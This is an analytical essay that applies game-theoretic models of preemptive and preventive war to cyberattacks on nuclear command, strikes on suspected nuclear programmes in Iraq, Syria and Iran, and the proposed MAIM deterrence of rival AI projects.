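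If both groups know V exactly, lasting peace is possible whenever V is at least F. The values of W and S don't matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects an attack. (Attacking at once is always an equilibrium as well.) Now let the benefits of peace vary a little, and give each group a private estimate of them. Even if both estimates are almost perfect, peace between equals is now possible only if

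V − F > W − S.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel distinguish the predatory motive, which is the temptation to attack a peaceful rival, from the preemptive motive, which is the advantage of attacking a rival who is attacking anyway. The predatory motive depends on F and V, and the preemptive motive depends on W and S. Strategic risk is the danger that two groups with different estimates will fail to coordinate on peace.

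Schelling's numbers show why such small errors matter. With h at 0.5, F is 0.5, W is 0 and S is −0.5. A state that estimates the value of peace at less than 0.5 attacks regardless of what it expects its rival to do. A state that estimates it at 0.55 gains only 0.05 by waiting if its rival also waits, and loses 0.5 by waiting if its rival attacks. A 10 per cent chance of attack is therefore enough to make it strike, and if errors of this size are common, its rival may well estimate the value of peace at less than 0.5.

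A state with an estimate of 0.6 then has to fear rivals with estimates of up to 0.55, who would attack only because they were afraid. The same reasoning continues until the estimate reaches 1. A state with that estimate thinks its rival's is as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees an even chance of being attacked, which is exactly its threshold for attacking. Peace therefore has to be worth at least 1, whereas 0.5 was enough when both sides knew its value. More accurate estimates add steps to this reasoning, but it still ends at 1.

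This changes how weapons affect peace. More weapons on both sides make war worse for everybody. If both sides know the value of peace, the added weapons can only help, because they lower F. Under strategic risk, they help only if they do not make a first strike too much worse for the victim than for the attacker. The invented numbers below illustrate the pattern that Chassang and Padro i Miquel derive.

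| | Striking first (F) | Both attack (W) | Suffering a first strike (S) | Peace must be worth, if both know its value | Peace must be worth, with private estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weapons | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Automatic rifles | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Large nuclear arsenals | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, rifles are destabilizing because most of the extra harm they do falls on the side that is surprised, whereas nuclear arsenals are stabilizing because it no longer matters who strikes first. They suggest that this may explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the peace in the Cold War while automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They don't test this statistically, and weapons and wars can occur together for many other reasons.

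Inequality can also make peace easier under strategic risk. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one, so both have less reason to strike first. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. But when both sides know the value of peace, inequality only increases the stronger group's temptation to attack.

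### What disruption adds

The last row of the table assumes that the victim of a nuclear attack can still retaliate. Retaliation requires sensors to detect the attack and communication links to carry leaders' orders, known together as nuclear command, control and communications. If an attacker could disable these systems and escape most of the retaliation, F might rise to 0.5 and W to −3 while S stayed at −5. Under strategic risk, peace would then have to be worth 2.5, nearly twice as much as with automatic rifles. Disrupting command systems can therefore remove the stabilizing effect of nuclear weapons even if all the weapons survive.

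The threatened side may reason the same way about its own network. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes a 1987 warning from Ashton Carter, later the American defence secretary, that the superpowers could come to fear the vulnerability of their command systems so much that they would seriously consider striking first.

Disruption also hides which side has the advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that cyber operations usually just support other military power, but that in a nuclear crisis they can undermine deterrence and make war more likely. A state that finds a flaw in its rival's command network cannot reveal it to impress the rival, as it could a new missile, because the rival would repair it. A routine update might also remove the flaw, which gives the attacker a reason to exploit it soon, perhaps together with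 conventional forces.

*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, builds on the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down and the worst outcome comes if neither does. The model adds uncertainty about whether one or both states have a cyber capability that works "left of launch", meaning before the enemy's missiles take off.

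A simple example shows why the secrecy matters. Suppose a state gets 1 if it stands firm and its rival backs down, −1 if the reverse happens, 0 if both back down and −10 if both stand firm and go to war. It stands firm only if it thinks its rival is at most 10 per cent likely to do the same. In the symmetric equilibrium, each state stands firm 10 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of crises end in war.

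If one state secretly finds a way to stop its rival's missiles, war is worth 0.5 to it instead of −10, and it always stands firm. The rival suspects nothing and still stands firm 10 per cent of the time, so 10 per cent of crises now end in war. If the rival knew about the capability, it would back down and there would be no war, but it would also start looking for the flaw. It would back down even if it only thought the chance that the capability existed was above 10 per cent, so a state without the capability also has a reason to hint that it has one. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* lists this incentive to misrepresent the balance of power among the underrated risks of attacking nuclear command.

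A frightened state has a reason to attack in Schelling's game, where it expects its rival to attack, but a reason to back down in chicken, where it expects its rival to stand firm.

Third, the victim may mistake disruption for the start of an attack. An intruder who only wants to read messages on a command network may leave the same traces as one who intends to disable it. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three problems that can combine in such a case. Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or how strong it is, misperception is seeing its actions wrongly, and misunderstanding is not knowing what the rival has seen or how much it trusts you. A state that finds the intruder may misperceive spying as sabotage and put its forces on alert. If the intruder's government does not know that the intrusion was noticed, it may misunderstand the alert as preparation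 for an unprovoked attack.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the danger depends on how a state builds its network. If everything passes through a few central points, disabling them is feasible and worthwhile, which creates a motive for deliberate nuclear use. If nuclear and conventional forces share sensors and links, an attack meant to blind the conventional forces can look like preparation for a strike on the nuclear ones. Complexity also makes accidents more likely. Schneider considers attacks that undermine trust in data the most dangerous.

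Schneider mentions North Korea as a state that might strike first after only a small scare about its command system. Its 2022 nuclear law allows preemptive use if a fatal attack on important strategic targets seems near. Under the law, the decision depends on how the leadership interprets an ambiguous warning, although outsiders cannot know how strictly the leadership would follow it. Schneider also complains that much writing on cyber operations and nuclear war, including the warnings, consists of untested guesses about what the technology can do and how leaders would respond.

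### Scouting before a battle

In a more optimistic model, good intelligence on both sides makes fighting less likely. Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, imagines two commanders who each secretly prepare one of two plans. One commander wins if the plans match and the other wins if they differ. Each then receives a report on the other's plan, correct with probability p for the first commander and q for the second. They fight only if both reports promise victory. Otherwise they withdraw and prepare again. The chance of a battle in each round is

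½·[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

The chance that the commanders fight is 25 per cent if each one's report is right half the time, 9 per cent if each is right nine times out of ten, and zero if both are always right. The commanders cannot both be in a winning position, so they fight only when at least one has misread the other, which is rare when reports are accurate.

If one side's reports are no better than a coin toss, however, the formula gives a 25 per cent chance of a battle, regardless of how good the other side's reports are. Blinding one of two well-informed commanders therefore raises the chance of a battle from 9 to 25 per cent and gives the other a 90 per cent chance of winning. Kuhle adds that a commander who forgets that his enemy also chooses when to fight will overestimate his own odds.

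The model is of little use for studying surprise attack, because a commander who expects to lose can decline the battle. Kuhle also solves the case in which one side can force the other to fight, as in a first strike. The chance of a battle is then 50 per cent in each round, and better intelligence no longer lowers it. When both sides can decline, intelligence postpones the battle, but the commanders have no option of peace and keep looking for a favourable opportunity. Even with reports that are 90 per cent accurate, the chance that they fight within ten rounds is 61 per cent.

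### Wargames with a cyberattack on nuclear command

Schneider and colleagues used a wargame because no recorded war has involved one side disabling the other's nuclear command. They ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, at venues including the Naval War College, Harvard, Stanford, and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a preemptive nuclear strike. A session lasted about three hours. For each scenario, the team wrote a response plan and its members explained their choices in a survey.

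The organisers randomly gave teams a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The vulnerability let the neighbour do the same to the team's state. Schneider and colleagues made both unrealistically powerful so that, if they found no effect, weaker real capabilities would be unlikely to have one.

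| | Neither | Vulnerability only | Exploit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert, first scenario | 28% | 28% | 41% | 38% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | – | – | 45% | about half as many |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | – | – | 82% | 92% |
| Nuclear attack, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nuclear attack, second scenario | 0% | 0% | 21% | 11% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario they were the least likely to put their forces on alert. They should have been the most dangerous teams if fear of losing one's weapons led to preemption. No team gave fear of its own vulnerability as a reason for nuclear use in its plan. Many players said their vulnerability had held them back, because they doubted their weapons would work.

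The teams with the exploit were more aggressive. Their most common reason for using it was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack, and some combined it with air strikes or special forces. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned operations against the neighbour's nuclear weapons, only four without a cyberattack on its command. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own cyber capability is more dangerous than fear of the other side's. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were almost equally uncertain, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability.

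In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's notation, the exploit raises F and the vulnerability lowers S. The players responded strongly to the exploit and hardly at all to the vulnerability, which supports the predatory motive and counts against the preemptive one. A defender of the theory could reply that the vulnerability also makes a team's own first strike less likely to work, which lowers F and W. The frightened players did reason more like players in a game of chicken.

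To make sure they could retaliate despite this vulnerability, some teams gave lower commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, so a cyberattack that destroyed nothing would have started a nuclear war. This is the choice in Schelling's warning model, accepting more mistaken launches in order to miss fewer real attacks.

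Only about 9 per cent of teams in the second scenario used nuclear weapons, so if the four groups were of similar size, the difference between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to about three teams. The greater use of alerts and of strikes on the neighbour's arsenal is better evidence. Seventy-one per cent of the players were American and only 16 per cent had nuclear expertise, so the results may not apply to the leaders of a state that expects to lose a conventional war.

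Each team also responded to a written scenario rather than a live opponent, and its choices had no effect on what the neighbour did next. The game can show how people react to danger, but it could not have produced the spiral in which one side's precautions frighten the other into taking more.

### Laboratory first strikes and the record of wars

Laboratory games pit players against real opponents, though with much smaller stakes. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players accumulate earnings over many rounds, and in any round one can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer deactivate the attacker. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no sign that players attacked out of pure spite, but players strongly feared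 that others would. Where players could trust each other, hostility fell considerably.

Simunovic reaches a similar conclusion in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis about a game in which attacking costs money and nobody has a clear incentive to do it. Under some conditions, people still paid to attack to protect what they had left, although they would have done better to remain passive. The mere existence of a threat could be enough to prompt an attack, even when it was unreasonable to expect the other player to carry out the threat.

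These experiments support Schelling's intuition better than the wargames do, probably in part because a first strike in Abbink and de Haan's laboratory is completely safe, since the victim cannot hit back. That is close to the best case for a nuclear attacker. In the wargames, groups also made the decisions, and they sometimes restrained their most aggressive member. One head of state who pushed for nuclear use reported being overruled and impeached by the rest of the cabinet.

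The historical record offers less support for the theory. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and judged only three to be preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. If Fearon is right to doubt that the advantage of striking first caused the First World War, only two clear cases remain.

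A count of wars cannot measure how often fear leads to an attack, because it leaves out the crises in which both sides were afraid and neither struck. The rarity of fear as a cause of war fits Schelling's first model, in which fear has no effect until the danger is already large. It fits less well with a theory in which small doubts spread until one side attacks, unless states have usually valued peace highly enough to stop the process.

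Another explanation is that striking first does political harm that the simple models leave out. In October 1973 Israel's leaders learned hours beforehand that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and decided not to strike first, largely because they feared losing American support. They were almost certain of war, so their choice was between W and S. If striking first would have lost them that support, W could be lower than S, in which case no probability of attack would have justified a preemptive strike.

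## What strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran show about the models

Few states have struck first because they feared an imminent attack, but several have attacked suspected weapons programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, the United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Israel and the United States have both bombed Iran since June 2025. Each time, as in the models, the attacking state had to judge a programme that it could see only in part.

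Comparing these cases with the models requires deciding what counts as building a bomb. Jelnov and colleagues count a target as building one if it is at an advanced stage, for example within a year or two of a bomb. Much of the disagreement about the four cases is over whether the target had reached that stage.

### Osirak: a strike on a reactor under inspection

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France, officially for peaceful purposes, but reactors also produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Israel had been considering an attack for years, and Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that it proposed a joint strike to Iran in 1977. Iran was not interested then, but in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, Iran bombed the reactor and did only minor damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem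 Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have made three, four or five bombs.

The reactor's existence and location were public knowledge, but Israel could not know how Iraq would use it, and later evidence suggests that the danger was smaller than Begin claimed. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that the reactor was poorly equipped to produce plutonium. France had promised to shut it down if it detected any use for weapons, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear ambitions* (2021) reports that declassified American cables suggest the European builders had already contained the risk. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds from Iraqi sources that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before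 the raid. If she is right, Iraq was more than two years from a bomb, and the raid was a mistaken strike in the models' sense.

Israel could reply that it was worried about what Iraq might do later, perhaps after expelling the inspectors. This is a normal motive for a preventive strike, but no intelligence about the present could have settled what Iraq would eventually do.

The raid also contradicts the assumption, in the full model by Jelnov and colleagues, that a target who opens his facilities proves his innocence and escapes attack. Israel bombed Osirak even though it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Fuhrmann argues that states with a history of war assume the worst about each other, so even real openness may not convince them.

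*The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a declassified American intelligence assessment, called the raid a significant setback for Iraq but judged that it had probably not changed its long-range nuclear ambitions. Reiter doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that it forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off the covert programme that brought the country to the threshold of a weapon ten years later. The models end with the attack, so they leave out the possibility that an attack gives the target a reason to build, as this one seems to have done.

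Israel's 1981 strike hit a single, well-known Iraqi reactor, but it made Saddam Hussein's nuclear program harder to watch. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) notes that American bombing of Iraq's nuclear plants in the 1991 Gulf War had limited success partly because the United States did not know which plants existed or where they were.

### Iraq in 2003: a false alarm and a target who would not clear himself

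After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered how much American intelligence had missed, and analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again. In October 2002 the American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It also found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme, which had ended in 1991.

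A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies were wrong in almost all of their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed a shortage of good information, errors in analysis and the agencies' failure to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. For example, the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came largely from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it.

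In the models, an alarm is new evidence with a known error rate. If analysts instead fill gaps with what they already believe, the alarm partly repeats the prior, and a leader who shares their beliefs may count them twice. Suppose that she and her analysts both start by putting the probability of a programme at 70 per cent, and that the new evidence is worthless, so the analysts still report 70 per cent. If she treats their report as independent evidence, her estimate rises to about 84 per cent. With a strike threshold of 73 per cent, she attacks even though she has learned nothing new about the programme.

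Saddam Hussein did little to correct the error. Jelnov and colleagues write that even many in his ruling circle believed he had the weapons. In their account, he thought revealing the truth would weaken him at home and in the Arab world and might encourage Iran and Israel to attack. He also expected his regime to survive, because he did not believe the coalition's ground forces would reach the heart of Iraq. He therefore admitted inspectors but did not fully cooperate with them.

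This resembles the innocent target in the model who would rather be attacked than open his facilities. But the model assumes that such a target knows what an attack would do to him. Saddam Hussein misjudged this, and might have cooperated fully if he had foreseen that he would lose his regime and his life. He may therefore have refused because he overestimated r1, his payoff from being attacked while innocent, rather than because he found opening up unbearable.

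Jelnov and colleagues call a strike after a correct all-clear the tragic outcome. Whether Iraq is an example depends on whose signal one counts. The American agencies raised a false alarm. But on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He was right, and the United States attacked anyway. A striker in the model attacks after an all-clear because she knows that many all-clears are wrong, whereas the Bush administration, as David Lake argued, had already made up its mind.

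The administration may also have had reasons for war unrelated to the weapons. Debs and Monteiro allow for such motives in their model, such as control of the target's resources. If the administration wanted to remove Saddam Hussein strongly enough, accurate intelligence would have taken away the main public argument for the invasion but might not have prevented it.

### Syria: one body of evidence and two decisions

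In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush refused, and Israel destroyed the reactor in September, before it began operating.

Bush gives his reasons in his memoir. His analysts were highly confident that the building housed a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium, so they had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. He thought the bombing itself would be easy but wrote, in a passage Fuhrmann quotes, that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would "create severe blowback".

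Israel and the United States were considering the same building, so they probably differed in what they stood to lose. In the simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that would lose 3 from war and 10 from a rival getting the bomb will attack once it thinks a programme is 30 per cent likely. If it would lose only 4 from the bomb, it waits until it is 75 per cent sure. Israel had fought several wars with neighbouring Syria and had much more to fear from a Syrian bomb than the United States did.

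Syria had not declared the reactor, and after the raid it bulldozed what remained, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria did not retaliate, and few leaders condemned the raid. Of the four cases, this one fits the models best, because Israel had accurate intelligence about a secret facility and could destroy it with one limited strike.

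Even so, the threat of a strike had failed to deter Syria, whose leaders knew what had happened to Osirak. President Bashar al-Assad may have gambled on escaping detection, as targets in the models sometimes do, or he may have underestimated Israeli intelligence. This case alone is not enough to tell whether he took a calculated risk or made a mistake.

### Iran: an open programme and an unknown intention

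Iran's enrichment programme was much less secret. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited its facilities almost every day, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent needed for a weapon. Radio Farda (2025) reports that, by the agency's standard, this was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

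The inspectors could nevertheless see less than they once had. In 2021 Iran stopped accepting the wider inspections it had allowed under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and in 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. Crisis Group, which tracks conflicts and negotiations, quotes an earlier warning from the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that Iran's refusal of access to monitoring equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of a country's nuclear material and equipment. Inspectors could still measure the declared uranium, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making, so they could not rule out a hidden plant.

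The United States and Israel disagreed about what Iran meant to do with its uranium. American intelligence concluded with high confidence in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was still not building a weapon. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had recently taken new steps towards a weapon and might have one within months or a year. President Trump said that Gabbard was wrong, and American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June.

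If building a bomb means having decided to make one, the United States attacked Iran after its own agencies had reported that Iran was not building one. Jelnov and colleagues instead define it as being within a year or two of having a bomb, and Iran may well have met that definition without deciding to make one. Iran therefore fits neither of the models' two choices.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Trump said that it had obliterated the nuclear programme. A leaked preliminary assessment by American military intelligence estimated that it had delayed the programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years. None of these estimates could account for the enriched uranium, because inspectors had lost track of it.

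The table shows how this happened. Most of the dates come from the IAEA's November 2026 report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). Israel National News describes the February report, and Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* covers the autumn events.

| Date | What happened to the monitoring |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds that Iran has broken its safeguards obligations. Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors plan to visit it the next day. |
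| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, later joined by the United States, bombs Iran's nuclear sites. The inspectors stop work, and the agency decides at the end of the month to withdraw them all. |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the agency. |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. |
| 20 November 2025 | The board passes another resolution, and Iran declares the Cairo agreement void. |
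| 27 February 2026 | The agency reports that inspectors have visited all but one of the undamaged facilities since June, but that it cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel start a second war, in which they hit nuclear facilities again. |
| September 2026 | The board refers Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. |
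| 13 November 2026 | The agency reports that inspectors have recently had access only to the Bushehr power plant, and that it cannot rule out a diversion of declared material. |

Inspectors have never seen the new plant at Isfahan. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, and diplomats believe it lies in a network of tunnels that the bombing targeted. Grossi said in March 2026 that much of the 60 per cent uranium was probably in those tunnels. Weiss (2026) adds in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that satellites have recorded vehicles moving near them. Tabnak points out that the November report does not prove that Iran has diverted material to weapons.

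A refusal to admit inspectors is normally a reason for suspicion, but bombing has made it harder to interpret. In a letter of 2 February 2026, which Newsday quotes, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Even a government with no plan to build a weapon might not want to reveal what had survived, since an accurate inventory would help an attacker choose targets. In the terms of Jelnov and colleagues, the strikes made openness riskier for innocent and guilty targets alike, so the striker can now infer less from a refusal.

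The models largely leave out strikes that damage the intelligence needed for the next decision. But with the payoffs from Ma and colleagues, building and strikes are much more common when both sides know that the striker's intelligence is poor. A successful raid could therefore make the following years more dangerous if some material survived.

The second war is consistent with this prediction, but it is weak evidence. The war began a day after the agency reported that it could not locate the uranium, and Trump has said repeatedly that the war's purpose was to keep Iran from making a nuclear weapon. But planning for such a war must have started much earlier, and American officials also cited Iran's missiles. Losing track of the uranium should also have discouraged an attack, since bombers cannot destroy a stockpile whose location is unknown. On 12 November 2026 Trump said that he did not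 need an agreement with Iran to end the war, and no talks on new limits to its nuclear activities had begun.

### Which programmes states attack

Four cases are too few to reveal a pattern. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorised one that never took place, asked another country for help with one or argued for one in private.

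They found that a state is more likely to attack another, or consider attacking it, if the two have fought before, if the target is highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverge. The effect of past fighting has a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* records that another team obtained the same result from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past violence seems to matter, but the data cannot show how much.

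Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters attacks. This agrees with the models of secret programmes, in which moderate retaliation does not make the striker less likely to attack after an alarm. A simpler explanation is that the rivals who can retaliate most effectively are often the ones whose weapons a state fears most, so fear of the weapon may offset fear of the response.

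Individual decisions suggest that such costs sometimes matter. Fuhrmann reports that the United States decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because it expected the military costs to be too high. Indian officials decided against bombing Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because they feared condemnation. Bush's refusal in 2007 also fits this pattern, though leaders may exaggerate noble or prudent motives afterwards. A statistical study of rare events can easily miss an effect that decides only a few of them.

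The case of Iran later tested the finding about past violence. Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. By October 2024 Israel and Iran were attacking each other directly, as Messmer (2024) recounts in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*. The missing condition was therefore present, at least for Israel, when the strikes on nuclear sites followed eight months later.

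Their other reason for doubting that an attack would come was that it would probably fail. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one essential facility, while Iran had many, perhaps including some secret ones, and the expertise to rebuild. Israel attacked anyway, after the fighting of 2024 had weakened Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. This made an attack less risky for Israel, even if it did not make lasting success more likely. Opportunity may therefore explain the timing better than any new intelligence about a bomb.

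Hostility could also explain both the suspicion and the strike. Most attacks on nuclear facilities took place during ongoing wars, in which a nuclear plant may be just one more target. Iraq's raids on Iran's Bushehr plant in the 1980s, for example, were part of a wider campaign against economic targets. Even in the four cases here, the striker regarded the target's government as an enemy, so it is hard to say how much the nuclear evidence contributed to the decision to strike.

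An ally can also make an attack possible or veto it, whatever the intelligence shows, but most of the models have only one striker. Israel asked the United States to bomb Syria before doing so itself, and American aircraft joined the attack on Iran nine days after Israel began it. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States for help with an attack on a South African nuclear plant, and did not pursue the idea after an unfavourable response.

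The attacks that never happened suggest that governments often hold back for reasons other than accurate intelligence. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and other governments seriously considered attacks on China, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. All five targets had real programmes and ended up with nuclear weapons. The governments considering these attacks were broadly right about the danger but still held back, whereas Iraq was invaded in 2003, when it had no nuclear programme. We would expect this pattern if the likely damage from a war mattered more to governments than the probability of a programme, or if they preferred to attack weak targets.

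These cases are also a biased sample. Historians know about them because the programmes later became famous or somebody opened the archives. There are few traces of states that a rival briefly suspected and then cleared, or of governments that decided against a programme for fear of attack. In the models, those are the most common outcomes when intelligence is good. Testing the effect of accurate intelligence would require a list of all suspected programmes, including those that turned out not to exist, and a record of what each rival's intelligence service believed at the time.

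## Whether states can see a rival's AI progress well enough to deter it

Governments may come to treat a rival's most advanced AI projects as they have treated suspected nuclear programmes. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

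The three fear superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which introduces the proposal, Hendrycks argues that governments already see AI as a means to military dominance and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot change this. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the most likely route to dominance as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and so produce better AI researchers. A country that began a recursion slightly ahead might finish with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate its rivals. It might also lose control of the AI it had built, which would endanger its allies too.

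Hendrycks and Khoja write that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This is Fearon's commitment problem, but the shift of power might be larger and faster than any a nuclear programme could cause.

Such sabotage would be preventive by the definitions used for nuclear programmes, and Burdette and Demelash use that word in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They reason that a rival with sole access to superintelligence would be an imminent threat, but the sabotage would have to happen before the rival had that access.

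### From espionage to attacks on data centres

A state following the scheme would first spy on its rivals' projects. If it found a rival seeking dominance, it might covertly sabotage a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. It could then escalate to overt cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds more severe options, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high above a country to disable its electronics. He thinks the most severe steps are much less likely than the mildest.

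Climbing this ladder slowly gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets the striker find out which methods work, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.)

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to disrupt. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories was also remarkably lax when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote. They want states to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable by not hardening them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They also want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

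Deterrence requires very good intelligence. The striker has to distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves consumers, early enough for sabotage to make a difference. Two of MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence concern what the striker can see. The striker must be able to monitor the red line, the activity that would provoke an attack, and the target must be unable to reach the dangerous capability without crossing that line.

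### Four obstacles to seeing a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can meet these demands. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that the United States and China could each miss a real bid for dominance or attack a project that posed no such threat. (Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published his reply with Khoja a month later.)

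Arnold's basic objection is that a state can't judge a rival's progress well enough from chips, data centres and total computing power, which are the easiest things to watch. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with its R1 model, built with much less money and hardware than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them.

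R1 did not put China in the lead, so no government following MAIM would have had reason to sabotage it. But the surprise shows that American observers had misjudged what a Chinese laboratory could do with its chips. The same misjudgement about a laboratory that was already ahead would be much more dangerous.

The physical evidence also does not settle what a project is for, just as it did not at Osirak. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has distinctive facilities and relatively few uses. Military and civilian AI often work exactly the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

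A rival's AI might also advance too quickly for other states to respond. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff" scenario, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to act.

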